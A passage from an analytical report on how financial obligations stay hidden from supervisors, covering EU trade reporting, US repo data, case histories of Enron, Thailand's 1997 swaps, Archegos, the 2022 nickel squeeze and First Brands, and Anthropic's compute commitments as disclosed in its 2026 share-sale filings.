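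Getting the contents of the two reports to agree appears to be the harder problem. ESMA collects similar two-sided reports on securities financing, such as repos and share loans. About 34% of those trades lacked a second report at the end of 2024. A year later, ESMA's slides still described mismatches in loan and collateral details as consistently high. For derivatives, repositories have had to compare additional fields since 29 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *EMIR Reporting*. Matching rates may therefore fall in 2026 even if firms report as carefully as before.

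Supervisors followed up on the errors. In one campaign, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the firms had reduced the number of misreported derivatives by at least half in 149 of those cases. Penalties were rare, with only one fine for EMIR reporting in the EU in 2024, of €90,000. Penalties this rare and small may be reasonable for typing errors, but they would do little to deter a company that could gain millions by hiding a contract.

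### Whether the second report is worth its cost

Many firms want to end two-sided reporting. When ESMA asked the industry about its reporting rules in 2025, most respondents raised dual reporting as a problem, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes interim report on simplification of financial transaction reporting* (2026). ESMA's July 2026 announcement listed two-sided reporting and reconciling the reports among the main causes of cost.

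ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends a "report once" system, in which a firm would send each trade to a single framework instead of reporting it separately under three laws. Whether one party or both should report is a separate question. Dillon Eustace's *MiFID Monitor* (2026) quotes expected savings of €250 million to €1 billion a year, but these are for the whole reform and don't show what the second party's report costs. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* gives the second half of 2031 as a possible date for the new system.

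Wilkes (2026) reported in *Report once* that critics doubted merging the three regimes would bring much benefit and thought the plan would fit poorly with single-sided reporting. A week later, he reported in *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting* that the industry may still get the single-sided reporting it wants.

ESMA's preferred short-term relief is to let more firms delegate their reports, usually to the dealer on the other side. EU law already makes banks report for small non-financial companies. Delegation still produces two reports, but the dealer generates both from one database. If the dealer has recorded the wrong amount, both reports will show it and still match. Wider delegation could therefore raise the official pairing rate while removing the independent check that pairing was meant to provide.

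The value of a second report depends on the parties. When two large banks trade, both have the systems to report, and each can catch the other's mistakes. A report from a small manufacturer with one swap adds little, because its bank has no obvious reason to hide the contract and the manufacturer may copy the bank's figures. A second, independent report is most useful when one party is a large fund or company whose dealers might be tempted to overlook something. Supervisors could keep the requirement for such firms and drop it for small ones, which would save part of the cost and keep most of the information.

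### A loan market with no record

US regulators faced a more basic problem with repos, because they lacked data on some of them. In a repo, a borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price, so the deal works like a short-term loan with the security as collateral. Regulators could get data on repos that went through a clearing house or a bank acting as an agent for both sides. They had little on bilateral repos, which the two parties arranged and settled directly, although these were worth trillions of dollars.

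The Office of Financial Research, a research unit within the US Treasury, began with a pilot in which nine dealers voluntarily supplied data on their bilateral repos for three days in June 2022. About three quarters of the lending against US Treasury securities had no haircut, so the lender advanced the full value of the collateral and had no cushion if its price fell. This was in part because many clients borrowed and lent at the same time, so their trades with a dealer partly offset each other. A supervisor who saw only one of these trades could have misjudged the risk.

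In May 2024 the office made the collection permanent and compulsory. Dealers with at least $10 billion of these repos outstanding on an average day had to start reporting daily in December 2024. Other large financial firms with at least $10 billion outstanding with non-dealer counterparties had to start in April 2025. The separate test for these firms was meant to capture trades that no dealer would report.

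The office went from a voluntary sample to daily data in about two and a half years, in a market that had developed without any common record. It helped that a small number of dealers handled much of the business, the contracts were short and similar to one another, and Congress had already given the office power to demand data. The office accepted gaps in the data, since two firms below the threshold can trade with each other without reporting it.

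### What a second report cannot expose

Two-sided reporting works best when one party leaves out a contract and the other reports it, because the repository then has an unpaired report that names the party that failed to report. That report can still be hard to find. If 10% to 12% of roughly 35 million records have no partner, a contract that one company has deliberately left out is one of about four million unpaired records, nearly all of them probably due to late reports or mistyped codes. Supervisors can make the search easier by starting with the largest amounts, or with firms whose counterparties keep reporting contracts that the firms do not. Better pairing also helps, because it leaves fewer innocent errors to search through.

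A second set of reports also makes it possible to estimate how many contracts both sides forgot. Suppose 9,000 contracts appear in the reports of both dealers and customers, 600 appear only in the dealers' reports, and 300 only in the customers'. Customers reported 9,000 of the 9,600 contracts that dealers reported, or 93.75%. If customers were just as good at reporting the contracts that dealers forgot, those 300 are 93.75% of a total of 320, so about 20 contracts are missing from both sets:

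contracts missing from both = (dealers only × customers only) / both = 600 × 300 / 9,000 = 20

The estimate assumes that each side forgets to report contracts independently of the other. If dealers and customers had also agreed to conceal another 200 contracts, none of the three counts would change, and the estimate would still be 20. Two-sided reports can therefore be used to estimate how many contracts were left out by mistake, but not how many the parties agreed to hide. Unlike Leitner's central body, a repository gives the parties no reason beyond the law to avoid agreeing to hide contracts.

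The two parties can also report a contract but conceal part of it. If a bank and a fund report a €50 million swap and sign a side letter that cancels it, their reports will still pair and match, because the repository compares the two reports with each other and neither party disclosed the letter.

Other contracts can legally go unreported because they fall outside the definition of a reportable contract. EMIR excludes anything that is not a derivative, deals within a single legal entity, and some deals between companies in the same group. A contract whose payments depend on the rental price of chips could count as a derivative, while an order for the chips themselves normally would not. Parties who want to avoid reporting therefore have a reason to choose a form of contract the law does not cover. Authorities can widen the definition later, as the London Metal Exchange did for off-exchange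 positions after its nickel crisis in 2022. Anyone setting up a register of compute contracts would have to decide at the start whether to include leases and guarantees.

Cross-border contracts create another gap in two-sided reporting. If an EU bank signs a swap with a US fund, only the bank has to report it in the EU. If the counterparty is instead a US dealer, it might report to an American repository, but European and American repositories do not routinely pair their records. Authorities could use the shared transaction identifier to match the two reports, but they would first have to agree to exchange the data.

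Even within the EU, most authorities can see only part of the database. National supervisors see data on the firms and markets they oversee, and central banks see mainly data on their own currency. ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, can see all of it. When two firms in different countries report different numbers of trades, neither country's supervisor can tell in advance which firm is wrong, so both may have to investigate.

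A company can also split one large position among its subsidiaries. Suppose it takes on $9 billion of exposure through subsidiaries in Dublin, New York and Singapore, with $3 billion in each. Even if the right party reports every contract under the right code, each authority would see only $3 billion. To find the full $9 billion, one authority would need the records of the other two and an up-to-date list of the company's subsidiaries.

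## Case histories of obligations that stayed hidden

After a collapse, investigators with legal powers can read both sides' contracts, emails and recorded calls, which few auditors or examiners could do beforehand. Their findings show who had evidence of a hidden obligation and why that evidence didn't reach the people who needed it. The five cases here involve an energy company, a central bank, an investment firm, a metals market and a maker of car parts.

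### Enron's prepaid gas

Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, borrowed billions of dollars through contracts that looked like sales of gas and oil. In an ordinary prepaid forward contract, a buyer pays upfront for goods that the seller will deliver later, and loses money if the market price falls before delivery. Enron's version, known as a prepay, included other trades that cancelled the price risk, which left only a loan.

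Most of the money came through two banks, Citigroup and Chase Manhattan. Chase Manhattan later became part of JPMorgan Chase. The last Chase deal closed on 28 September 2001, just before the end of Enron's financial quarter. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Case History* (2002) describes the deal's three contracts. The third party, alongside Chase and Enron, was Mahonia, a company in Jersey that Chase controlled.

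1. Chase paid Mahonia $350 million. In return, Mahonia promised to pay Chase the market value of 127.9 million units of gas on 26 March 2002.
2. Mahonia paid Enron $350 million, and Enron promised Mahonia the same market value on the same day.
3. Enron promised to pay Chase a fixed $355.96 million on that day, and Chase promised Enron the market value of the same amount of gas.

The price of gas made no difference to what Enron would owe:

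| Payment due on 26 March 2002 | Gas at $2 a unit | Gas at $4 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Enron to Mahonia | $256 million | $512 million |
| Mahonia to Chase | $256 million | $512 million |
| Chase to Enron | $256 million | $512 million |
| Enron to Chase, fixed | $356 million | $356 million |
| Enron's net payment | $356 million | $356 million |

Enron had in effect borrowed $350 million for six months at about 3.4% a year. But it reported the money from its prepays as cash from operations and included the obligation to repay in its trading liabilities, which totaled about $20 billion in 2000. On its tax returns, it treated the prepays as loans so it could deduct the interest.

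The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002) listed $8.6 billion of Enron prepays, of which $4.2 billion was still outstanding. Roach (2002), in *The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse*, calculated that correct accounting would have raised Enron's reported debt for 2000 from about $10 billion to $14 billion and cut its reported funds from operations from $3.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

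#### Who knew

The banks' staff understood that the prepays hid Enron's debt. A Chase banker wrote in 1998 that Enron loved these deals because it could "hide funded debt from their equity analysts", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Knowledge and Participation of Financial Institutions in Enron Prepays* (2002). Citigroup's investment bankers estimated Enron's debt with prepays included, and their estimates exceeded the reported figure by 38% in November 1999 and by 57% to 92% in April 2001.

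Even so, no bank seems to have known the total. Chase staff were surprised to learn in October 2001 that Enron had $5 billion of prepays outstanding. Analysts at the main credit rating agencies told the subcommittee that they had known nothing about the prepays until Enron went bankrupt.

Citigroup also raised $2.4 billion for prepays by selling bonds to large investors without telling them where the money would go. In 1999 it accepted a side agreement in which Enron promised to repay $190 million early. The promise was unwritten because Enron would have had to record the deal as debt if it had put the promise in writing.

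#### A confirmation that went through the client

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, would accept a prepay as a trade only if the third party was an independent business and the parties bore real price risk. Mahonia had no employees and £10,000 of capital. In September 2001 Andersen asked Mahonia to confirm four statements about its independence, including that Chase neither owned it nor consolidated it in Chase's accounts.

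Andersen let Enron send the letter and collect the reply. The SEC's *Complaint* against JPMorgan Chase alleges that Enron and Chase staff worked on the reply together. The version Mahonia signed said only that Chase did not own Mahonia, and left out the words about consolidation. Such a reply would not meet the current auditing standard.

Andersen's staff knew that Enron wanted to raise cash without reporting debt, so Andersen was not simply a victim. The firm's staff once advised Enron's chief accounting officer to disclose more about the prepays, but he declined.

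In a recorded call, Enron and Chase staff discussed whether the gas volumes in a contract might exceed the pipeline's capacity. An excess wouldn't matter commercially, because the gas would go straight back to Enron, but they agreed that it might "raise a red flag". A verifier who compared the volumes with the capacity might have noticed that nobody could have intended to deliver the gas.

#### How the prepays came out

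When Enron went bankrupt, JPMorgan Chase demanded $1.1 billion from insurers that had guaranteed deliveries to Mahonia. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the sales were disguised loans, and a judge denied the bank's request for a ruling without a trial, according to the International Chamber of Commerce. The judge found it suspicious that Enron had sold gas and agreed to buy back identical quantities on the same day, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

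The SEC (2003) announced that JPMorgan Chase had agreed to pay $135 million and Citigroup $120 million, although Citigroup's payment also covered its work for another energy company. Neither bank admitted or denied the allegations, so the SEC's complaint alone proves little, but the emails, recordings and contracts that the Senate staff collected support it. Supervisors also required JPMorgan Chase to strengthen its risk management, according to the Federal Reserve's *Joint Press Release* (2003).

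In April 2003, FASB's *Amendment of Statement 133 on Derivative Instruments and Hedging Activities* changed the accounting rule. If a derivative includes a significant element of borrowing at the start, the borrower must report all of the derivative's cash flows as financing. FASB named cash paid up front and prices away from the market as typical signs of borrowing, but set no numerical test because companies can structure such deals in unlimited ways. The new rule would have kept the $350 million out of cash from operations, whether or not Enron prompted the change.

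### The Bank of Thailand's forward dollars

In 1997 Thailand's central bank had promised others most of the dollars it reported as reserves. It was holding the baht at about 25 to the dollar while investors sold baht, expecting it to fall. Each time the bank bought baht to support the price, it paid in dollars, and everyone could see its reserves shrink.

A currency swap, in which two parties exchange currencies now and reverse the exchange later, postponed the problem. Leaving out interest, a defence of the baht with $1 billion worked like this:

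1. The central bank sold $1 billion in the market and received 25 billion baht. Its reserves fell by $1 billion.
2. It then swapped the 25 billion baht for $1 billion with a commercial bank, and promised to reverse the exchange in six months. Its reserves returned to their earlier level.

The published reserves did not change, although the central bank now owed $1 billion. It would also lose money if the baht fell. At 40 baht to the dollar, it would have to pay $1 billion for baht worth only $625 million.

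At the end of June 1997, Thailand reported reserves of a little over $32 billion. In August the central bank disclosed about $23 billion of forward commitments to deliver dollars. Subtracting the commitments leaves about $9 billion, less than a third of the figure investors had been watching.

The central bank's own dealing records contained the full amount. The commercial banks on the other side had records of their own swaps, which didn't look unusual because swaps made up 57% of Thai foreign-exchange trading before July 1997. Reserve figures counted the dollars a country held, and no international standard required the country to also publish how many dollars it had promised to deliver.

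Thailand gave up the fixed exchange rate on 2 July and disclosed the forward commitments the following month as part of its rescue by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An official inquiry, the Nukul Commission, later examined the swaps. *Bank of Thailand's swap operations in 1996* (Tongurai, 2005) compares the commission's view of them with the central bank's. The forward commitments were not the only cause of the crisis. Kawai and Takayasu, in *The Economic Crisis and Financial Sector Restructuring in Thailand*, write that weaknesses in the country's banks and companies made it worse.

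Crises in several countries in the late 1990s showed that poor information about reserves had hidden financial weaknesses (Kester, 2001, *International Reserves and Foreign Currency Liquidity*). In 1999 the IMF and a group of central banks designed a standard reporting template with sections on reserves, scheduled payments, payments that might fall due, and other details. The template includes forwards, options, guarantees and unused credit lines (IMF, 2000).

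On this template, Thailand would have reported its $32 billion of reserves in one section and its $23 billion of promised dollars in another. But each country fills in its own template, so the reform limits selective presentation but does much less to prevent false entries. The IMF revised the template in 2009 and the guidelines in 2012 (IMF, *Reporting Guidelines for the Data Template on International Reserves*).

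### Archegos and its banks

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, used total return swaps to build very large positions in a few companies' shares. In these swaps, a bank typically buys shares and pays the client any rise in their price, while the client pays the bank a fee and covers any fall. The bank is the owner of record, so the client's name need not appear in public filings on share ownership.

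Suppose a fund has $6 billion. It deposits $1 billion as margin with each of six banks, and each bank gives it $5 billion of exposure to the same shares. Each bank's records show a $5 billion position with a 20% cushion. The fund's total exposure is $30 billion, so a 20% fall in the shares wipes out all its money. If the banks then sell, they sell six times as many shares as any of them had planned for, and the price falls further. Acharya and Bisin modelled this spillover.

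Archegos could not meet its margin calls when share prices fell, and defaulted on 25 March 2021. Its banks lost about $10 billion, according to Hetzner (2021), and Credit Suisse alone lost $5.5 billion.

Credit Suisse had ample warning in its own records. By April 2020 Archegos's potential exposure was more than ten times the bank's $20 million limit, and by September Archegos's positions at the bank had reached $9.5 billion, according to *Factbox-Key points of Credit Suisse Archegos postmortem*. The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin, but instead asked Archegos to add bets against the market to balance its portfolio. BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral at Archegos's request in the two weeks before the default.

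These findings come from a report that Credit Suisse's board commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021). Drawing on more than 80 interviews, the firm concluded that the bank's staff had all the information they needed to see the danger. The report is strong evidence about Credit Suisse, since a bank has little reason to publish unfounded criticism of itself, but much weaker evidence about what the other banks knew.

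Regulators had some of the data too. US rules required swap dealers to file quarterly risk reports, as the commentary *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out. The two Credit Suisse companies it names as holding the swaps were both in London, so Britain's version of EMIR should already have required them to report the trades to a repository. But someone would still have had to add up Archegos's positions across banks and countries.

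Banks could also ask Archegos about its positions elsewhere, but the answers might have been false. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud, after prosecutors argued that Archegos had lied to its banks about its portfolio.

US dealers began reporting swaps on individual shares to repositories in November 2021, under rules that predated the collapse. The SEC also proposed requiring holders of very large swap positions to disclose them publicly, but never adopted the rule. Credit Suisse moved all its hedge-fund clients to margin requirements that rise with the risk of their positions.

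### Nickel contracts outside the exchange

In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) found that much of the risk in its nickel market came from contracts it could not see. Several companies had large short positions, which gain when the price falls and lose when it rises. A nickel producer may have a good reason to hold a short position, because if the price rises, the metal it sells later will bring in more money and offset the loss.

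A producer that is short 100,000 tonnes of nickel must find $1 billion in cash for margin when the price rises by $10,000 a tonne, and it can't use nickel that is still in the ground. If it splits the position equally among private contracts with five banks, each bank sees only 20,000 tonnes. The banks may offset their own risk by selling nickel on the exchange, but the exchange then sees five banks and not the single client behind them. Press reports at the time said the largest holder, the Chinese producer Tsingshan, was short about 150,000 tonnes, with only about 30,000 of that held directly on the exchange.

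Nickel prices began to rise sharply after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. On 7 March some of the largest short holders began missing margin payments on their private contracts, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman, quoted in Recycling Today's *LME nickel report finds outsized positions involved*. When a short holder doesn't pay, its bank may have to buy nickel to protect itself, which pushes the price up and triggers more margin calls. On 8 March the price doubled to more than $100,000 a tonne within hours. The LME cancelled the day's nickel trades and suspended the market for the first time since 1988, according to Reuters' *LME to decide nickel reforms by end of first quarter*.

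Banks and brokers had records of their clients' private contracts, but no one was responsible for combining them. The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, said this was one reason the exchange had struggled to identify the problem, according to the South China Morning Post. The LME later said that the interaction between private trades and its own market was the largest driver of price swings from 4 to 8 March, and that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had acknowledged this.

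The LME stood to benefit from that explanation, because traders who lost money on the cancelled deals blamed the exchange. Oliver Wyman analysed data from on and off the exchange, but it worked for the LME. Its review did not cover the LME's own decisions, which the LME (2023) left to the regulators' separate inquiries. The evidence that private positions drove the price is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the exchange would have acted in time if it had known about them.

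After the crisis, the LME introduced daily price limits of 15% and required reports of off-exchange positions. Oliver Wyman recommended that members also tell the exchange when a client's position exceeds a set size or the client misses a large margin call. A missed margin call is particularly useful to report because it shows that the client is running out of cash, as well as how much it owes.

### First Brands' invoices

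First Brands, an American maker of car parts, went bankrupt in September 2025. It had borrowed from ordinary lenders and raised money through factoring, which means selling unpaid invoices for slightly less than the amount owed. Suppose it delivers $10 million of oil filters to a retailer that will pay in 90 days. A finance company called a factor pays First Brands $9.7 million now and receives the retailer's $10 million later. If this is a real sale, First Brands has swapped one asset for another and reports no new debt.

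The arrangement depends on the invoice being genuine and on nobody else having bought it. If First Brands sold the same invoice to two factors, it would receive $19.4 million and owe $20 million, but the retailer would pay only $10 million. First Brands could cover most of the remaining $10 million by selling an invented invoice for $9.7 million. The factors would receive their money on time and see nothing wrong, as long as the company could keep selling invoices.

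The route of the payments made such a scheme harder to spot. Customers paid First Brands, which then passed the money to one large funder, Point Bonita, as Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* explains. A payment from First Brands showed only that it had cash that day, whereas a missing payment from a customer would have revealed an invented invoice.

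#### Totals that could not be added

The company's advisers found more than $3 billion of liabilities from factoring and similar finance, on top of over $6 billion of known loans, according to SFNet's *Lender Clash Over First Brands Collateral Spotlights Off-Balance Sheet Risks* (2025). The early court papers divided the obligations as follows:

| Type of finance | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | $6.1 billion |
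| Borrowing by special-purpose vehicles | $2.3 billion |
| Factoring | $2.3 billion |
| Supply-chain finance, in which a financier pays suppliers early and the company repays it | $0.8 billion |

The rows total $11.5 billion, but National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* (2026) warns against adding them because the court papers did not define the categories consistently. Several lenders had relied on the same reports from the borrower. Afterwards, nobody could match those reports to actual invoices and stock.

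Investigators later traced $105.9 million of customer payments and could match only $4.4 million to invoices that factors had bought, according to Chapter11Cases' *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures*. The sample was small and dated from after the bankruptcy, so it doesn't show that 96% of the factored invoices were false. A court-appointed examiner found $1.4 billion of invoices with no trace in the company's records, according to Artvoice's *Who Really Killed First Brands Pt 5* (2026). The series is sympathetic to the founder, which makes its report of this finding somewhat more credible.

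The factors could have asked a retailer directly whether it had ordered the goods on a $10 million invoice, but many funders relied on First Brands' paperwork instead. The company's auditor was another possible check, but the examiner reported that First Brands had picked its auditor so that it could "do what we want", and had paid bonuses to staff who booked adjustments that inflated profit margins. He wanted to investigate the auditor's work further, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026).

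Bloomberg Tax's *First Brands Probing Billions of Off-Balance-Sheet Financing* (2025) reported that concern about off-balance-sheet financing had spread among investors before the bankruptcy, and that a board committee had already begun to investigate. By then it was too late to save the company. In January 2026 prosecutors charged the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. Both pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against them remain unproven, although Artvoice reports that two other executives have confessed.

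The case has so far led to prosecutions and lawsuits but no new reporting rule. Existing law already deals with part of the problem. Texas law treats a transfer of invoices as a sale rather than a loan if the contract calls it a sale, except where there is fraud or intentional misrepresentation, but a legal definition cannot prove that the invoices exist. The full amount may never be known, because the examiner spent his $7 million budget and the court refused to give him more.

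### Three kinds of failure

In the Archegos and nickel cases, nobody had the duty to add up a client's contracts across banks. Each bank could describe its own contract accurately without knowing how much the client owed in total. Solving this required a shared record and an authority responsible for calculating the total and acting on it; better bookkeeping at any one bank would not have been enough.

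In other cases, someone asked and was given false information. According to prosecutors, First Brands gave its lenders false invoices and accounts, and Archegos misled its banks. Andersen's letter to Mahonia also received a false answer. The usual remedy is to get a reply directly from an outsider, but a separate legal name is not enough to show that the outsider is independent, since Mahonia had one and still belonged in practice to one of the parties.

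In the Enron and Thai cases, people knew about the contracts but classified them wrongly or left them out of the figure that mattered. Enron's prepays were on its balance sheet, under a heading that made them look like trading. Two-sided reporting would not have helped much, because Enron, Mahonia and Chase could have reported all three contracts to a repository and every report would have paired and matched. Only someone who read the three contracts together would have seen that they amounted to a loan.

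These failures can occur together. Enron classified loans as trades and supported the classification with a misleading letter, while no bank added up the loans. Correcting the accounting rule alone would not have stopped Citigroup from accepting an unwritten promise.

| Case | Main failure | Evidence that would have exposed it | Who had the evidence | When it was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
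| Enron | Wrong classification | All the contracts in one deal, read together | Enron and its banks | When they signed, up to several years before the bankruptcy |
| Bank of Thailand | Commitments left out of the reserve figure | The central bank's list of dollars promised for later delivery | The central bank | When it signed, before the July 1997 devaluation |
| Archegos | Nobody added up the parts; lies to banks | The total of its swaps at all banks | Each bank had its own part | Daily, and at least six months before the default for Credit Suisse's part |
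| Nickel | Nobody added up the parts | Each client's total position, on and off the exchange | Banks, brokers and the clients | Before prices jumped in March 2022 |
| First Brands | Alleged lies to lenders | Customers' direct replies about their invoices | The customers | As soon as a factor was offered an invoice |

All of this evidence existed before the crisis, most of it in ordinary business records. But no routine check in any of the five cases brought the obligation to public attention in time. Each became known when someone ran short of cash or lenders lost confidence.

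### What exposed cases can't show

Inquiries into collapses do not cover companies that hid a contract and prospered, or cases where the checks worked. If an auditor finds an omitted contract and the company quietly adds it to its accounts, there is no collapse and usually no inquiry. The five cases may therefore make checks look less effective than they generally are.

For the same reason, we cannot estimate a rate from five cases. If one in ten concealed obligations ends in a public crisis, five cases suggest about 50 concealed obligations, but if only one in 100 does, they suggest about 500. The inquiries contain no evidence that favors either figure. Five cases are also too few to show which of the three failures is most common, since two or three more cases of one kind would change the ranking.

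Hindsight also makes the clues look more obvious than they were. An investigator who already knows that Enron's prepays were loans can search a million pages for an email that confirms it. In 2000 an analyst would have seen only a large trading liability at a company whose business was trading. Even finding a prepay would not have shown that a company was about to fail, because Chase had apparently arranged similar deals for seven other companies.

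Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 companies are hiding a large obligation, and that a warning sign appears at 60% of them and at only 5% of the others. The sign will appear at 60 companies that are hiding an obligation and 495 that aren't, so about eight of every nine warnings will be false. The warning will look obvious to investigators after one of the 60 collapses, but a supervisor acting on it beforehand would have had to investigate all 555 companies.

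## AI compute and chip deals traced through company filings

Investigators traced the hidden obligations at Enron and First Brands only after the companies had failed. Compute contracts can be traced earlier because most of them involve at least one listed company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best test. It published no accounts until October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Outsiders could then compare its figures with what they had pieced together from its suppliers.

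### Anthropic's total

Companies register shares with the SEC on Form S-1 before selling them to the US public, and they often submit confidential drafts first. Reuters saw one of Anthropic's drafts in September 2026. Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

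The amounts for the six partners reproduce both numbers, in billions of dollars:

Broadcom 161.2 + Google 111.1 + Amazon 110.0 + xAI 84.5 + Microsoft 31.4 + AMD 20.0 = 518.2

The $518 billion total for Anthropic's six contracts includes $413.7 billion (80%) in minimum payments under four contracts with cloud companies. The amount for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, is a maximum because Anthropic could largely cancel that contract on 90 days' notice. The amount for the chipmaker AMD is an estimate because that contract had no fixed price.

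Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave no total. Anthropic had almost certainly not filled in the figure yet, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) described it as redacted. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the sentence, which has empty brackets after the dollar sign. Lawyers use such brackets for numbers they will add later. Third-quarter revenue was also blank, and Anthropic supplied both figures a week later.

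The table of contractual obligations had been empty for much longer. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found it blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing, although Anthropic had changed the table's categories and expanded its footnotes between filings. So for nearly five months, SEC staff could read about individual deals without seeing the completed table.

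Outsiders reached different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments using its IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals named in the filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), Fortune got $542 billion to $567 billion from the same filing by adding an estimate for future Google chips to $417 billion of existing agreements.

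Anthropic first published a total for its compute commitments, $895.4 billion, on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It raised the total to $900.9 billion in a filing on 10 November, which must have been Amendment No. 2 because its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The payment schedules below come from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

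| When Anthropic expects to pay | 2 November filing | 10 November filing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $380.9 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |

Anthropic could pay for the first year from the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. The middle period's payments are harder to cover because they average about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Anthropic can meet those payments only if it keeps growing or raises more money.

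### What the total includes

Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not firm because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. That leaves $681.6 billion, or 76%, firm, close to the 80% in the September draft.

Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements that fix no dollar amount. Most of this is for Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. The outside estimates of about $800 billion were lower than Anthropic's total even though they included those chips.

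Outsiders could add up only the deals Anthropic described. The seven suppliers with stated amounts account for about $644 billion, even if each contract runs to its maximum. The remaining $250 billion or so of commitments probably consists of data-centre leases, power contracts and smaller computing deals. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) notes that the total includes contracts Anthropic signed after 30 September, so some of the remainder may also be new. A careful reader of the October filing would therefore have missed more than a quarter of the commitments.

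The completed obligations table could also have misled readers, because it contains only about $320 billion, of which $313.8 billion is purchase commitments. The other $575 billion appears only in the overall total and presumably consists mostly of leases that have not started and contracts signed after the quarter ended.

Some costs have no fixed amount. Global Data Center Hub found power and data-centre agreements, with initial terms of 20 years, that require Anthropic to cover fuel costs without a cap. If gas prices rise, Anthropic will owe more under the same agreements.

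The ECB's $4.5 trillion total exceeded a rebuilt version of the Federal Reserve's total by about $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's presence in the ECB's sample can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's November total would be at most $1.08 trillion even if it included everything the company left out. The ECB also used accounts to mid-2026, before Anthropic signed some of these contracts.

All these numbers are Anthropic's own. The SEC does not certify a prospectus, and the figures for the first half of 2026 were unaudited. But Anthropic and its underwriters can be sued if the prospectus is materially false, so it is much better evidence than a press release.

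### Who owes whom

The table lists the largest named contracts. The amounts come from Tom's Hardware, except the one for Google, which is a later figure from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Backlog means a supplier's remaining performance obligations.

| Supplier | What Anthropic owes | Period | When Anthropic can leave | Where the supplier's side appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
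| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of rent | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | On a default | Broadcom's sales and guarantees, and the accounts of the companies that own the chips |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it | Alphabet's cloud backlog |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods end in January and March 2027 | SpaceX's filings |
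| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it | Amazon's cloud backlog |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for any capacity Microsoft has not delivered | Microsoft's backlog |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses certain targets or seriously breaches the contract | Nscale's accounts |
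| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | If Lambda misses delivery milestones, among other cases | Lambda's accounts |

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay, with a final settlement. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would still owe Google the remaining $21.3 billion.

The SpaceX contract has a similar headline value but is much less binding. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so once the initial periods are over, Anthropic could end it with three months' notice, paying roughly $9.3 billion over that time. SpaceX can end it on the same notice, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the capacity until 2029.

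A signed contract may also depend on something outside both parties' control. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time. Nscale can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic warned investors that some suppliers depend on loans and guarantees from third parties, and might deliver late or not at all if they lost that support.

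### Broadcom's part in the chip leases

Google designs the chips known as tensor processing units, or TPUs, with Broadcom, which produces them. Anthropic leases many of them from special-purpose vehicles. One such deal, for $63 billion, was announced on the day of the public filing. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), summarising Fortune, describes the following chain:

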